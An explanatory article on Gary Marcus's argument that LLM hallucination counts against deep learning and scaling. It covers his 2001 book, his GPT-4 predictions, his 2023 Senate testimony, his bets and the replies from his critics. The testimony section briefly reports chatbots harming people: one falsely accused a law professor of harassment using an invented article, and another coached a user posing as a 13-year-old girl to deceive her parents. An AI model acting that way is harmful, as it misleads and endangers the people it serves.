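# Gary Marcus's use of hallucination as evidence against deep learning and scaling

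## Why does Marcus think hallucination counts against deep learning?

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of current artificial intelligence. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how children learn to inflect words, under the psychologist Steven Pinker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014 he founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he became a public figure in the AI debate in 2023, when he sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a US Senate hearing. One of his oldest complaints is that AI systems state falsehoods fluently. He attributes this to how the systems work and holds that making them larger will not stop it.

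The systems in question are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. During training, a program feeds the network some text, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions. Deep learning is the general name for training networks with many layers, and LLMs are its most prominent product.

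A hallucination is a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked it to invent anything. Marcus sometimes prefers the word confabulation, which comes from the study of human memory. Scaling means improving models by making them larger and using more training data and computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling current methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Marcus thinks hallucination comes from next-word prediction itself. If so, larger models that work the same way should still hallucinate.

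### Individuals and kinds

The idea is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) challenged the neural networks that psychologists then used as models of thought. These were mostly multilayer perceptrons, which pass signals from input units through a hidden layer to output units. He argued that the mind does several things these networks did not do in their usual form. One is to distinguish individuals, such as Felix, from kinds, such as "cat". People know things about both, and they know that a fact about one individual need not hold for another. Someone who hears that Aunt Esther won the lottery does not assume that Aunt Elaine won it too.

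A typical network of that period could not represent the difference. Its input units stood for properties, such as having four legs or whiskers, and it represented an animal by switching on the units for that animal's properties. Two horses with the same properties switched on the same units, so the network could not tell one horse from the other, or either from the pair. Marcus argued that giving each horse its own unit would not solve the problem, because something else would still have to determine which horse was in view. People do this largely by tracking where a thing has been. He cited an experiment in which three-year-olds learned that a toy bear in a bib was called Zavy. When the experimenter moved the bear and put its bib on an identical one, the children still used the name for the original. A network that Marcus trained on the task favoured the second bear.

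A related problem is that a network of this kind stores all its facts in one set of weights. Teaching it a new fact about one person changes weights it also uses for similar people, so its outputs about them change too. Marcus trained a small network on 16 people and then taught it that one of them, Aunt Esther, had won the lottery. The network learned this but also began to output that 11 of the other 15 had won. He called such overgeneralization "the inevitable downside" of a property that the field admired, the automatic spread of learning from one case to similar ones. Others had noticed the same tradeoff. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of research in which new learning suddenly erased old learning, traces both the networks' ability to generalize and their forgetting to the single set of shared weights.

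This kind of error had a known fix. After one network was trained on the facts that penguins are birds and cannot fly, it wrongly classified them as fish with gills. James McClelland and two colleagues fixed this by mixing the penguin facts with the old ones during training. Marcus rejected this as an account of human learning because the network had to rehearse all 56 other facts each time it repeated the new one, and nobody learns that way. His objection is much weaker when applied to engineering. LLM training mixes its material on a vast scale, so it is closer to the training of the repaired penguin network than to that of the network that wrongly attributed lottery wins.

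Marcus now presents the book as an early warning. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, wrote that he had warned in 2001 that hallucinations would emerge "as a form of overgeneralization" in systems without database-like means of separating individuals from kinds. This is partly right, because he did describe a mechanism by which a network gives one person another person's properties, and he did call it inevitable. But he was describing a small network that had just learned one fact, years before LLMs existed, and he called the fault overgeneralization rather than hallucination. In the opening chapter he also restricted his criticism to multilayer perceptrons, adding that he could not rule out alternatives not yet proposed.

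Marcus's own accounts of the book's main point vary, too. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he identifies its crux as a different weakness, the failure of networks on cases unlike their training data. He gave Leah Hoffmann an example in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998, he trained networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers, and they failed systematically on odd ones. The Aunt Esther example shows a different problem, because her relatives were in the training data. The 2001 book is best read as identifying one plausible source of later hallucinations, not as forecasting how LLMs would behave.

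### Henrietta and Harry Shearer

Marcus gave his fullest explanation of why LLMs hallucinate in a May 2025 piece, *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, which starts from two examples. The first, which a reader had sent him in 2023, was an LLM's false statement that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. The second was a short biography of the actor Harry Shearer from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. It correctly said that Shearer voices characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it called him British, though he was born and raised in Los Angeles, and named the bassist David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. It also left out that Shearer had co-written the film.

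Marcus argues that readers see human-sounding prose and assume that a human-like process produced it. People made that mistake in the 1960s with Eliza, a program that matched keywords and returned stock phrases. An LLM, he argues, works more like the party game Mad Libs, in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made story. In Shearer's case, the template is roughly "this person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [something]", and the model fills each blank with words that tend to occur together in its training text. Shearer's name and *Spinal Tap* appear together often enough for the model to fill that blank correctly. But it wrongly calls him British because he belongs to groups such as actors, comedians and musicians, which include many British people, so words for those groups often occur near the word "British".

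The same account also explains the Henrietta example, though more loosely. Gary Oswalt illustrated a book with Henrietta in its title, and Marcus suggests that this was "perhaps enough" to tie the name to Gary Marcus. He thinks the account also explains invented references in research papers and made-up cases in legal briefs, since the model gets the form of a citation right and fills in the details with whatever is likely.

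Finally, nothing checked the draft biography against Shearer's Wikipedia page. A quick search would have corrected nearly all of its errors, and the first screen of that page would have corrected most of them. Marcus blames the lack of a check on LLMs having neither a database of records, of the kind any business keeps about its customers, nor a world model, which is an internal representation of things and their properties that a system can update and consult.

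The "British" error follows the same pattern as Aunt Esther's lottery, in which an individual picks up a property common among similar individuals. David Stanhill is harder to explain that way, because no real, similar person seems to have supplied the name. Marcus also reconstructed the whole account after the fact, without examining the training text or looking inside either model, so he shows how such errors could arise but not that these ones arose that way. The Shearer case is poor evidence about what a network does unaided, because AI Overviews draws on search results. It is therefore not a pure LLM, meaning a model that answers from its trained network alone, without search, code or other tools. Its mistake does show that a system with access to the right page may still fail to use it.

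In *Humans versus Machines: The Hallucination Edition*, Marcus attributed hallucination to three causes: LLMs do not distinguish truth from falsehood, they lack reasoning reliable enough to guarantee their inferences, and they cannot check their own work. He wrote that the same statistical process produces both true and false sentences, and that it would make some errors "even with perfect data". The three causes are not equally well supported. The first depends on whether a network has any internal sign of truth, which is an empirical question, and he offers no measurement. The third fairly describes a network that answers directly, but developers can build a checking step around the network.

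### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after the words "Harry Shearer is a" a model gives "American" a probability of 0.6, "British" 0.3 and all other words together 0.1, and that only "American" would make the sentence true. If the model samples words according to their probabilities, it will be wrong 40% of the time, but if it always picks the most probable word, it will always be right. For a less famous American actor, though, the model might give "American" 0.3 and "British" 0.6, and then always picking the most probable word would produce the wrong answer every time.

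More data could make errors much rarer. With enough text about Shearer, the probability of "American" might rise to 0.99, and sampling would err once in a hundred times. A biography with 20 such facts, each independently right 99% of the time, would still contain at least one error about 18% of the time. At 99.9% per fact, the figure falls to about 2%. But in Marcus's view, the model would still be choosing likely words rather than looking up facts, however much data it had. It would still have no entry for Shearer, and it would still fill in details about people who are rarely written about from text about similar people.

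This arithmetic doesn't set a minimum error rate, though. A process that is fallible in principle can still be wrong only once in a million times. Developers can also train a model to abstain, or say that it does not know, when no answer is probable enough. The guess rate measures how well a model does this. It is the share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10 has a guess rate of 20 out of 30, or 67%. Abstention removes false statements without changing what the model knows, which matters for an argument that infers a flaw in the design from false statements.

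### From errors to architecture

That argument rests on four premises:

- An LLM produces true and false statements by one process, choosing words that are likely in context.
- Likely words are sometimes false, especially in details about particular people and things.
- A pure LLM has no separate record of facts against which to check what it writes.
- Scaling gives the same process more text and more capacity, and adds no such record.

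Marcus draws three conclusions that need different amounts of support. The most modest, that errors will persist, follows from the premises about likely words and missing records if "persist" means only that some errors will remain.

He also concludes that scaling will not cure the problem, but he tends not to distinguish between two meanings of "cure." If it means no errors at all, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise about scaling. If it means errors rare enough not to matter, the premises don't settle the question, because they describe what kind of process an LLM is and not how fast its error rate falls as it grows, which has to be measured.

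Marcus's boldest conclusion is that AI needs a different architecture, but this does not follow from the persistence of errors. Persistent errors are a reason to abandon a design only if that design cannot make them rare enough for the job and another design can. So the argument also needs the premise that no improvement to neural networks alone, whether from more data, better training or learned abstention, will make their false statements rare enough for them to be trusted, and that adding explicit symbols and records will. That is a prediction about two research programmes, and an inaccurate biography of Harry Shearer is not enough to establish it.

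Marcus also draws this conclusion from how strange the errors are. As Scott Alexander restated the argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the models make mistakes that no person would make, so they must lack the skill of modelling the world, and they will stay deficient until somebody adds it. This argument is stronger than a count of errors because it is meant to identify what the models lack. But it depends on the assumption that training cannot produce that skill, which is the point in dispute.

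Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, has by Marcus's account come to agree that pure LLMs are not an adequate route to general intelligence. But Scientific American reported that he has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, told the magazine that adding a hand-made symbolic element was probably a mistake.

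### The remedy

Neurosymbolic AI, the approach that LeCun and Sutton reject, combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or databases. Marcus wants to keep neural networks for what they do well, such as recognizing patterns and handling language, and have another part of the system store facts in a form that a program can look up, compare and correct.

Marcus sketched that other part in his 2001 book. Each individual has a record with a fixed identifier, like a social security number, while everything else about the individual may change. He thought an ordinary address book was too rigid a model because its columns are set in advance, whereas people can learn entirely new kinds of facts, so he proposed storing separate propositions. To learn that Socks the cat is hiding in a cabinet, the system adds one proposition about Socks and leaves its knowledge of every other cat unchanged.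 Likewise, recording that Aunt Esther won the lottery would not make the system treat her relatives as winners. For Shearer, the system could store one proposition giving his nationality and another giving the name of his character, and a program could compare a draft biography with both before anyone saw it.

Explicit storage would also let people inspect a system and give it orders. Marcus told Kaspersen, in *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), that a user can ask a database for every entry matching a postal code, but that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had no interpretable inner structure to query. He made a similar point to Hoffmann, saying that telling an LLM not to hallucinate is no use if it cannot judge whether it is hallucinating. In *A very very brief history of AI so far*, a set of slides from May 2023, he wrote that people keep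 imperfect but fairly reliable world models while LLMs do not, and that developers typically have to retrain an LLM fully to give it new knowledge.

The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. In 2001 Marcus acknowledged that he could describe how a brain might store propositions but not the machinery that would work on them. Someone also has to fill in the records and keep them correct. The neural part of the system would have to work out which record a loosely worded question is about, and it could get this wrong. Marcus told Hoffmann that combining neural networks with classical AI would not be enough to produce a machine that can observe something and build a structured account of how it works, though it "might get us part of the way there".

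In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still call neurosymbolic hybrids the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, and describe the field as a "broad church". As Marcus defines it, the field includes some of the products he criticizes. In his 2025 essay on o3 and Grok 4, he counted an LLM that writes and runs Python code as neurosymbolic, because the Python interpreter is a symbolic system. By that definition, a company can adopt part of his remedy by giving its model such a tool, without replacing the neural network.

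## What did Marcus predict, and what did he tell the Senate?

### Two essays from 2022

Marcus made his best-known forecasts about larger language models in two essays from 2022. In March he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had reported that their language models performed better the more data they were trained on, a pattern the researchers called scaling laws. Marcus objected that they had measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

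Marcus relied on other people's results for his claims about truthfulness. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling began to falter on some measures, including truthfulness and reasoning. Google researchers had concluded in a paper that making such models bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. Readers can check those findings against the papers he cited, but his own forecast is harder to check because he hedges it with "may" and "perhaps", despite announcing a wall in the title, and gives no date or measure of returns.

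On Christmas Day, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Marcus posted *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, which made seven predictions about a model OpenAI had not yet released. He expected GPT-4 to amaze people. But he also expected it to keep GPT-3's faults if, as rumoured, its architecture was essentially the same.

The third prediction was that "fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced". In related predictions, Marcus said GPT-4 would make stupid errors that were hard to foresee, reason unreliably, and not hold consistently to human values, including truthfulness. Programmers would not be able to feed its output straight into other software with predictable results. In the seventh, he predicted that scaling would help only up to a point, and that trustworthy general AI would come from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning.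 Within a decade, "maybe much less", researchers would shift their focus from scaling LLMs to combining them with other techniques. He hoped that if all seven predictions came true, the field would see that it was time to move on.

A test could in principle contradict the word "common", but Marcus named no test or rate. Some of his predictions were also hard to prove wrong. For instance, he expected GPT-4 either to resist answering medical questions or to produce dangerous nonsense "occasionally", so only a model that answered freely and almost never erred would have contradicted him. The third prediction also combined two different problems, because he went on to warn that people would use the model to mass-produce misinformation. A falsehood that a user asks for is not a hallucination, and a model that stopped making things up unasked could still be very useful to propagandists.

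OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called it both amazing and a failure. He wrote that it had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability he had raised a year before, and that hallucination "remains rampant" in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was using GPT-4. He supported this with one recent example from Bing and with OpenAI's description of the model's limitations. He granted that GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors, though as far as he could tell "only quantitatively better". A quantitative improvement still bears directly on a prediction about how common hallucinations are.

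The prediction about scaling was even harder to judge. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, like GPT-3, trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. It did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used. Marcus complained about this secrecy, which made both his case and OpenAI's harder to support because outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the further training.

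### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Two months later Marcus testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In his written testimony he warned of systems that "fluently confabulate" and of their "inherent unreliability". He did not use the word "hallucination" there, but he did when he spoke. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), two senators raised the problem before he did. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said ChatGPT could be a convincing liar, producing "what people call hallucinations", and worried about people asking it about drug interactions. Chris Coons said generative AI could deliver wildly incorrect information with authority.

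Marcus began using the word "hallucinate" late in the hearing, when Blumenthal asked which uses of AI needed the strictest rules. One of his answers was medical misinformation. "We have systems that hallucinate things," he said, and they would hallucinate medical advice, some good and some bad. Soon after, he told Senator Cory Booker that he had "anticipated the hallucinations" and pointed to his December essay, which he had included in the appendix to his testimony.

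Marcus's two main examples illustrate different dangers. His written testimony included a story about aliens controlling the Senate, which GPT-4 had composed on request. The story shows how easily people could misuse the model to produce propaganda, but it isn't evidence that the model gets facts wrong when asked for the truth. Marcus left it out of his spoken statement. He did describe a harmful hallucination there, in which a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He argued that the more often such things happen, the easier it becomes for anyone to deny genuine evidence. A lawyer had told him that defendants were already starting to claim that plaintiffs had made up legitimate evidence.

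He also mentioned a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a suicide, and another that had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Both are examples of dangerous advice rather than invented facts. Senator Amy Klobuchar gave a clearer example of hallucination. Her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to tell voters where to go instead. It sent them to 1234 Elm Street, an address she called completely fake.

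Blumenthal asked Altman whether independent laboratories should give models something like nutrition labels. Altman liked the idea. "These models are getting more accurate over time," he said, but he gave no error rates, and nobody asked him for any. He thought users understood fairly well that the models still made mistakes and that they had to check what a model told them, but he worried that they would check less as the models improved.

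Marcus asked to return to the same question. He too wanted labels, but he told Blumenthal that accuracy was hard to measure without knowing what a model had trained on. If the training data already contains the test material, a good score may show only that the model has memorized it, and be a poor guide to how the model will handle something new. This was a reason to be cautious about any claim that models were becoming more accurate, including Altman's, but it didn't show that his claim was false.

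Senator John Kennedy wanted specific rules in plain English. Marcus gave him three proposals:

- a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines
- a nimble agency to monitor systems after release, with the power to recall them
- public funding for research on AI that can reason about what it is doing

In explaining the last of these, he asked for money to make models more trustworthy "rather than just funding models to be bigger". He made a similar point to Booker about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said that he had signed it to draw attention to the problems and that he didn't think a pause was realistic.

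His funding request depended on his belief that size alone would not make models reliable, but he did not argue for that belief at the hearing or tell the senators that deep learning was the wrong approach. The closest he came was telling Senator Mazie Hirono that getting AI to understand harm "may require new technology". He predicted that in 20 years people would look back on the AI of 2023 and laugh at how unreliable it had been. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, was perhaps 50 years away. So he expected AI to become much more reliable eventually, but he disagreed with Altman about how that would happen.

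The senators later sent further questions. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated 13 June, Marcus (2023) repeated the proposals for a national agency and a safety review, and added audits and licensing. He did not discuss hallucination there, but wrote that generative AI was a poor foundation for systems that could reason about human values.

### From "still common" to "not fast enough"

In the following years Marcus kept his position but changed his wording. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he looked back at the Nautilus essay and wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions for the year, one of which was that there would be no robust solution to hallucinations. That November, Mind Matters' *Another Warning That the AI Bubble Is Near Bursting…* reported his view that systems of this type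 had no principled solution to the problem.

These statements are harder to disprove than the one from December 2022, which would be false if hallucinations became rare. Even if developers cut errors by nine-tenths, it could still be true that nobody had found a robust or principled solution, because Marcus did not say how low the error rate would have to go before he counted the problem as solved.

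Marcus's claim about diminishing returns became firmer over time. In 2022 he qualified it with "perhaps". By late 2024 others in the field were using similar language, and he told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the Nautilus essay, which he said was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The phrase is an old one in economics, so he presumably meant its use for LLMs. His summary also makes the essay sound narrower than it was. In the passage on diminishing returns, he wrote about scaling's failure to improve truthfulness and reasoning in the models of the time, and a model can improve a great deal on both without being AGI.

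Marcus (2025) then declared without hedging, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune on 19 February 2025, that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars into the idea. This is a different claim from the one about hallucination. AGI had not arrived by February 2025, whatever was happening to error rates, but an approach can still be making progress even if it has not reached a very distant goal by a given month. The word "pure" narrows the claim further, since companies by then were adding search, code execution and new kinds of training to their models.

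Marcus reused his GPT-4 forecast for GPT-5. At the end of *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he told readers that almost every word came from the GPT-4 essay, with the model's name changed and a few lines trimmed. This was a fair test of whether his objections still applied a generation later, but it kept the original's vague standards. Readers still had no figure for how often GPT-5 would have to hallucinate for the word "common" to apply. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and in his review of that year Marcus called it underwhelming and wrote that it "didn't solve hallucinations". He also wrote that LLMs still weren't reliable and that faith in scaling as a route to AGI had dissipated.

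By November 2026 Marcus had shifted his emphasis to money, arguing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that the AI industry's finances were starting to fail. He recalled his warning that LLMs were unreliable, and thought that studies showing poor returns for companies using them seemed to support it. He acknowledged an argument that things were improving, but said that even if they were, they might not improve "fast enough to justify the trillions being invested".

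He didn't say that he accepted the argument, so this wording concedes little. But it makes the speed of improvement matter, which it didn't when he spoke of problems as solved or unsolved. It also ties reliability to a financial question that depends on many other things. A company may get a poor return from AI because the model hallucinates, because the software costs too much, or because its staff never learned to use it. Investors could also lose their money even if a model became reliable enough for most work. Falling share prices are therefore weak evidence about hallucination in either direction.

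### How he has graded himself

Marcus reviews his predictions in public more regularly than most forecasters in this debate, and he gives himself high marks. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", allowing a possible exception for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He also wrote that his seven predictions about GPT-4 had largely held true for every model released in 2024, with the one about the future of the field still pending.

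Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and marked 17 of them as high confidence. By his own count, 16 of those 17 were correct. In an author's note under another post, on why superhuman AGI was not near, he wrote that "nearly all" of his predictions since 2001 about the limits of neural networks "have held true."

A score like 16 out of 17 depends on what Marcus chose to predict. One of his high-confidence predictions for 2025 was that AGI would not arrive that year. He was answering Elon Musk, who had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. But most forecasts that a dramatic event won't happen within a year come true, so a long run of them is less impressive than it sounds. A further problem with the hallucination predictions is that Marcus both chose the words "robust" and "common" and decided whether they still applied.

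He has admitted to one clear error, about the market. In the November 2026 essay, he wrote that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, which had really surprised him.

### Bets

A bet could have settled what "solved" means, because both sides would have had to accept its terms. Marcus tried at least once to make one about hallucination. In an interview published by The Star in 2025, he recalled that two years earlier Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. This is only Marcus's recollection, and it doesn't include how the two would have decided who had won.

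In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, forecast on X that LLM hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Marcus joined the discussion, which Nieman Lab described as a proposed bet among several experts. In 2024 Marcus offered Musk a much larger bet, but it was about AGI. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take up the bet.

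The bet that did go ahead is with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would have to put his chance of winning above about 91% for the bet to look favourable to him. They write that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and should not be read as a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

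Two of the tasks mention hallucination. One is to write engaging short biographies and obituaries, similar in length and quality to those in the New York Times, "without obvious hallucinations". Google's AI Overviews failed at this kind of job with Harry Shearer. The other is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. A third task, following and summarizing a new film, also rules out making up events. The remaining seven include understanding novels, mastering new video games, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

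The bet is an imperfect test of Marcus's views on hallucination. Brundage could win even if AI failed at both biographies and legal briefs, provided it managed the other eight tasks. He could also lose after AI had mastered both, if it fell short on prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries. The terms don't specify how many briefs a system must write. A system that invents a case in one of every hundred briefs might pass if the judges read ten and fail if they read a thousand. The mathematics task is more exact, since a later clarification suggests 20 papers and requires success on all of them.

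The terms also allow systems to use tools, rather than requiring a pure LLM. The judges are to consider what is feasible at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide. A neural network that checked every citation against a legal database could therefore count towards a win for Brundage, although it would be close to what Marcus has recommended since 2001.

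The bet is still open. Marcus had predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and in his review of that year he wrote that none had solved more than four, "or maybe any". That was his own count, but a panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, and they may take months to do so after 2027 ends.

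## How did those who expected scaling to work reply?

### The flaws get fixed

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that the failures Marcus found in each language model tended to disappear in the next. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus points to simple tasks that it fails and says they need real understanding, and a year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does them. The critics then find slightly harder tasks.

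Alexander tried Marcus's own examples on the newest version of GPT-3. In January 2020, Marcus had published a list of prompts that its predecessor, GPT-2, completed badly. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". The new GPT-3 gave "Greek", and it got between five and seven of nine such prompts right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked. He also retested six failures from an article about the original GPT-3 by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, the original GPT-3 wrote that someone died after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. The newer version kept the drinker alive and scored 4.5 out of 6 overall. Alexander allowed that people might have some kind of intelligence that no GPT would ever match, but he didn't think any of Marcus's examples had identified it.

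In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up. But he saw "zero qualitative change" because, he said, the newer models had absorbed more and longer sequences of words and still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

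Alexander's test was also flawed, because he retested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran nearly the whole set. GPT-3 had succeeded on 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020, and the 2022 version succeeded on 40 of 80 (50%). The 2022 version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but it failed some questions that the 2020 version had answered correctly. For example, when six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, the 2020 version correctly counted seven frogs, and the 2022 version counted five.

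This was the fairer test, but it doesn't show that progress had stalled. With so few questions, a five-point rise is compatible with a much larger real improvement or with none, and Davis and Marcus marked the answers themselves. Strictly speaking, the test also didn't measure hallucination, because it checked whether GPT-3's continuations were consistent, not whether they were true. When GPT-3 continued a prompt about a photograph of four composers by stating that it was taken in Paris in 1918, Davis and Marcus marked this a success because the date fitted the composers' lifetimes.

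*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures of GPT-3. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had put the questions into the training data. However, someone had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out.

To settle the dispute, both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a lasting failure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks that even a "GPT-10" would do poorly without new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The test is clear, but nobody is likely to run it, because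 developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them.

Marcus also accepted two of Alexander's forecasts as bets. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that AI must include symbol manipulation at 80%, against 34%. Both forecasts concern the first AGI, so neither bet can be settled until one exists.

A better test for hallucination would ask every model new factual questions and set in advance the error rate that counts as failure. It could show whether scaling makes false statements rare, but not whether a world model is missing, because Marcus treats better scores as compatible with its absence. He allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. No score can prove him wrong about the missing world model unless he says how hard a model must be to break before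 he would credit it with one.

Others have graded Marcus's record. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, Marcus complained that pundits such as the economist Tyler Cowen called him "always wrong" without any evidence. Dave Goldblatt's March 2026 project, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, contradicts that verdict. Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them. In an online discussion that Frontpage copied, he said the evidence supported 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41% of the 63 about a financial bubble.

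These figures are weak evidence. No person checked the scores, and Goldblatt conceded that Claude's verdicts came without reasons or sources. One critic found that the claims marked as supported included the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. It is also somewhat circular to use LLMs to judge whether Marcus is right that LLMs are unreliable.

### Further training will solve it

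Besides enlarging a model, developers train it further after it has learned to predict text. They use judgements of its answers to make the kinds of answers the judges preferred more likely. In 2023, several people in the industry expected such work to end hallucination soon.

In June 2023, Altman said he thought OpenAI would get the hallucination problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt…*). He was speaking in New Delhi with Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who was trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes. Bagler had told him that hallucination became a serious problem when a recipe came out wrong.

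Altman's two years ran out in June 2025. That September, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) described the problem as "stubbornly hard to fully solve", so his company was still talking about it. The vaguer half of his forecast held up better, because OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. The deadline has also passed for Suleyman's forecast that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025. His forecast failed if "largely eliminated" means that users no longer have to worry about them.

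Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was less hopeful. She told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word, "and so there will be some rate" at which they do it inaccurately. Her point is close to Marcus's own premise, but she did not conclude that the method should be abandoned.

By 2025, those who expected scaling to work had placed their hopes in reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to work through a problem before answering. Benjamin Todd, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), argued that these models were much better at the tasks Marcus was then citing because they could double-check their work. Marcus had seen an early version of the idea in 2022, when researchers raised GPT-3's scores by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Davis got a wrong answer with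 this method on his first try, when he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow would take that long to be born.

Marcus replied in 2025 that models still did not reason reliably. He also says that researchers have changed their minds about size. His conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, covers why people are quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis, according to its blurb. If the recent gains came from new kinds of training, they support his view that size alone is not enough. But reinforcement learning applied to a neural network is still deep learning, so the same gains count against his larger claim that deep learning is the wrong approach.

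### People make mistakes too

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he suspected that models hallucinate less often than people, though in more surprising ways. He added that the comparison depends on how hallucination is measured. On this view, Marcus expects models to meet a standard that people don't meet either.

Alexander had made a similar argument in 2022. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He pointed out that young children reason worse than adults, but nobody concludes that they lack some part of the brain. He suspected that people build their logical abilities out of simpler pattern-matching, and that a large enough network might do the same. One child is a very small sample, but the comparison weakens the argument that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty, because children make many such mistakes and later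 outgrow them.

Marcus answered that human error is the wrong standard. People are lousy at arithmetic, he wrote, but nobody could claim to have built an AGI by showing a machine that gets sums wrong. The more ambitious aim is to do better than people where people are weak. The causes of error also differ, in his view, because people keep a fairly reliable model of the world and LLMs don't keep one at all.

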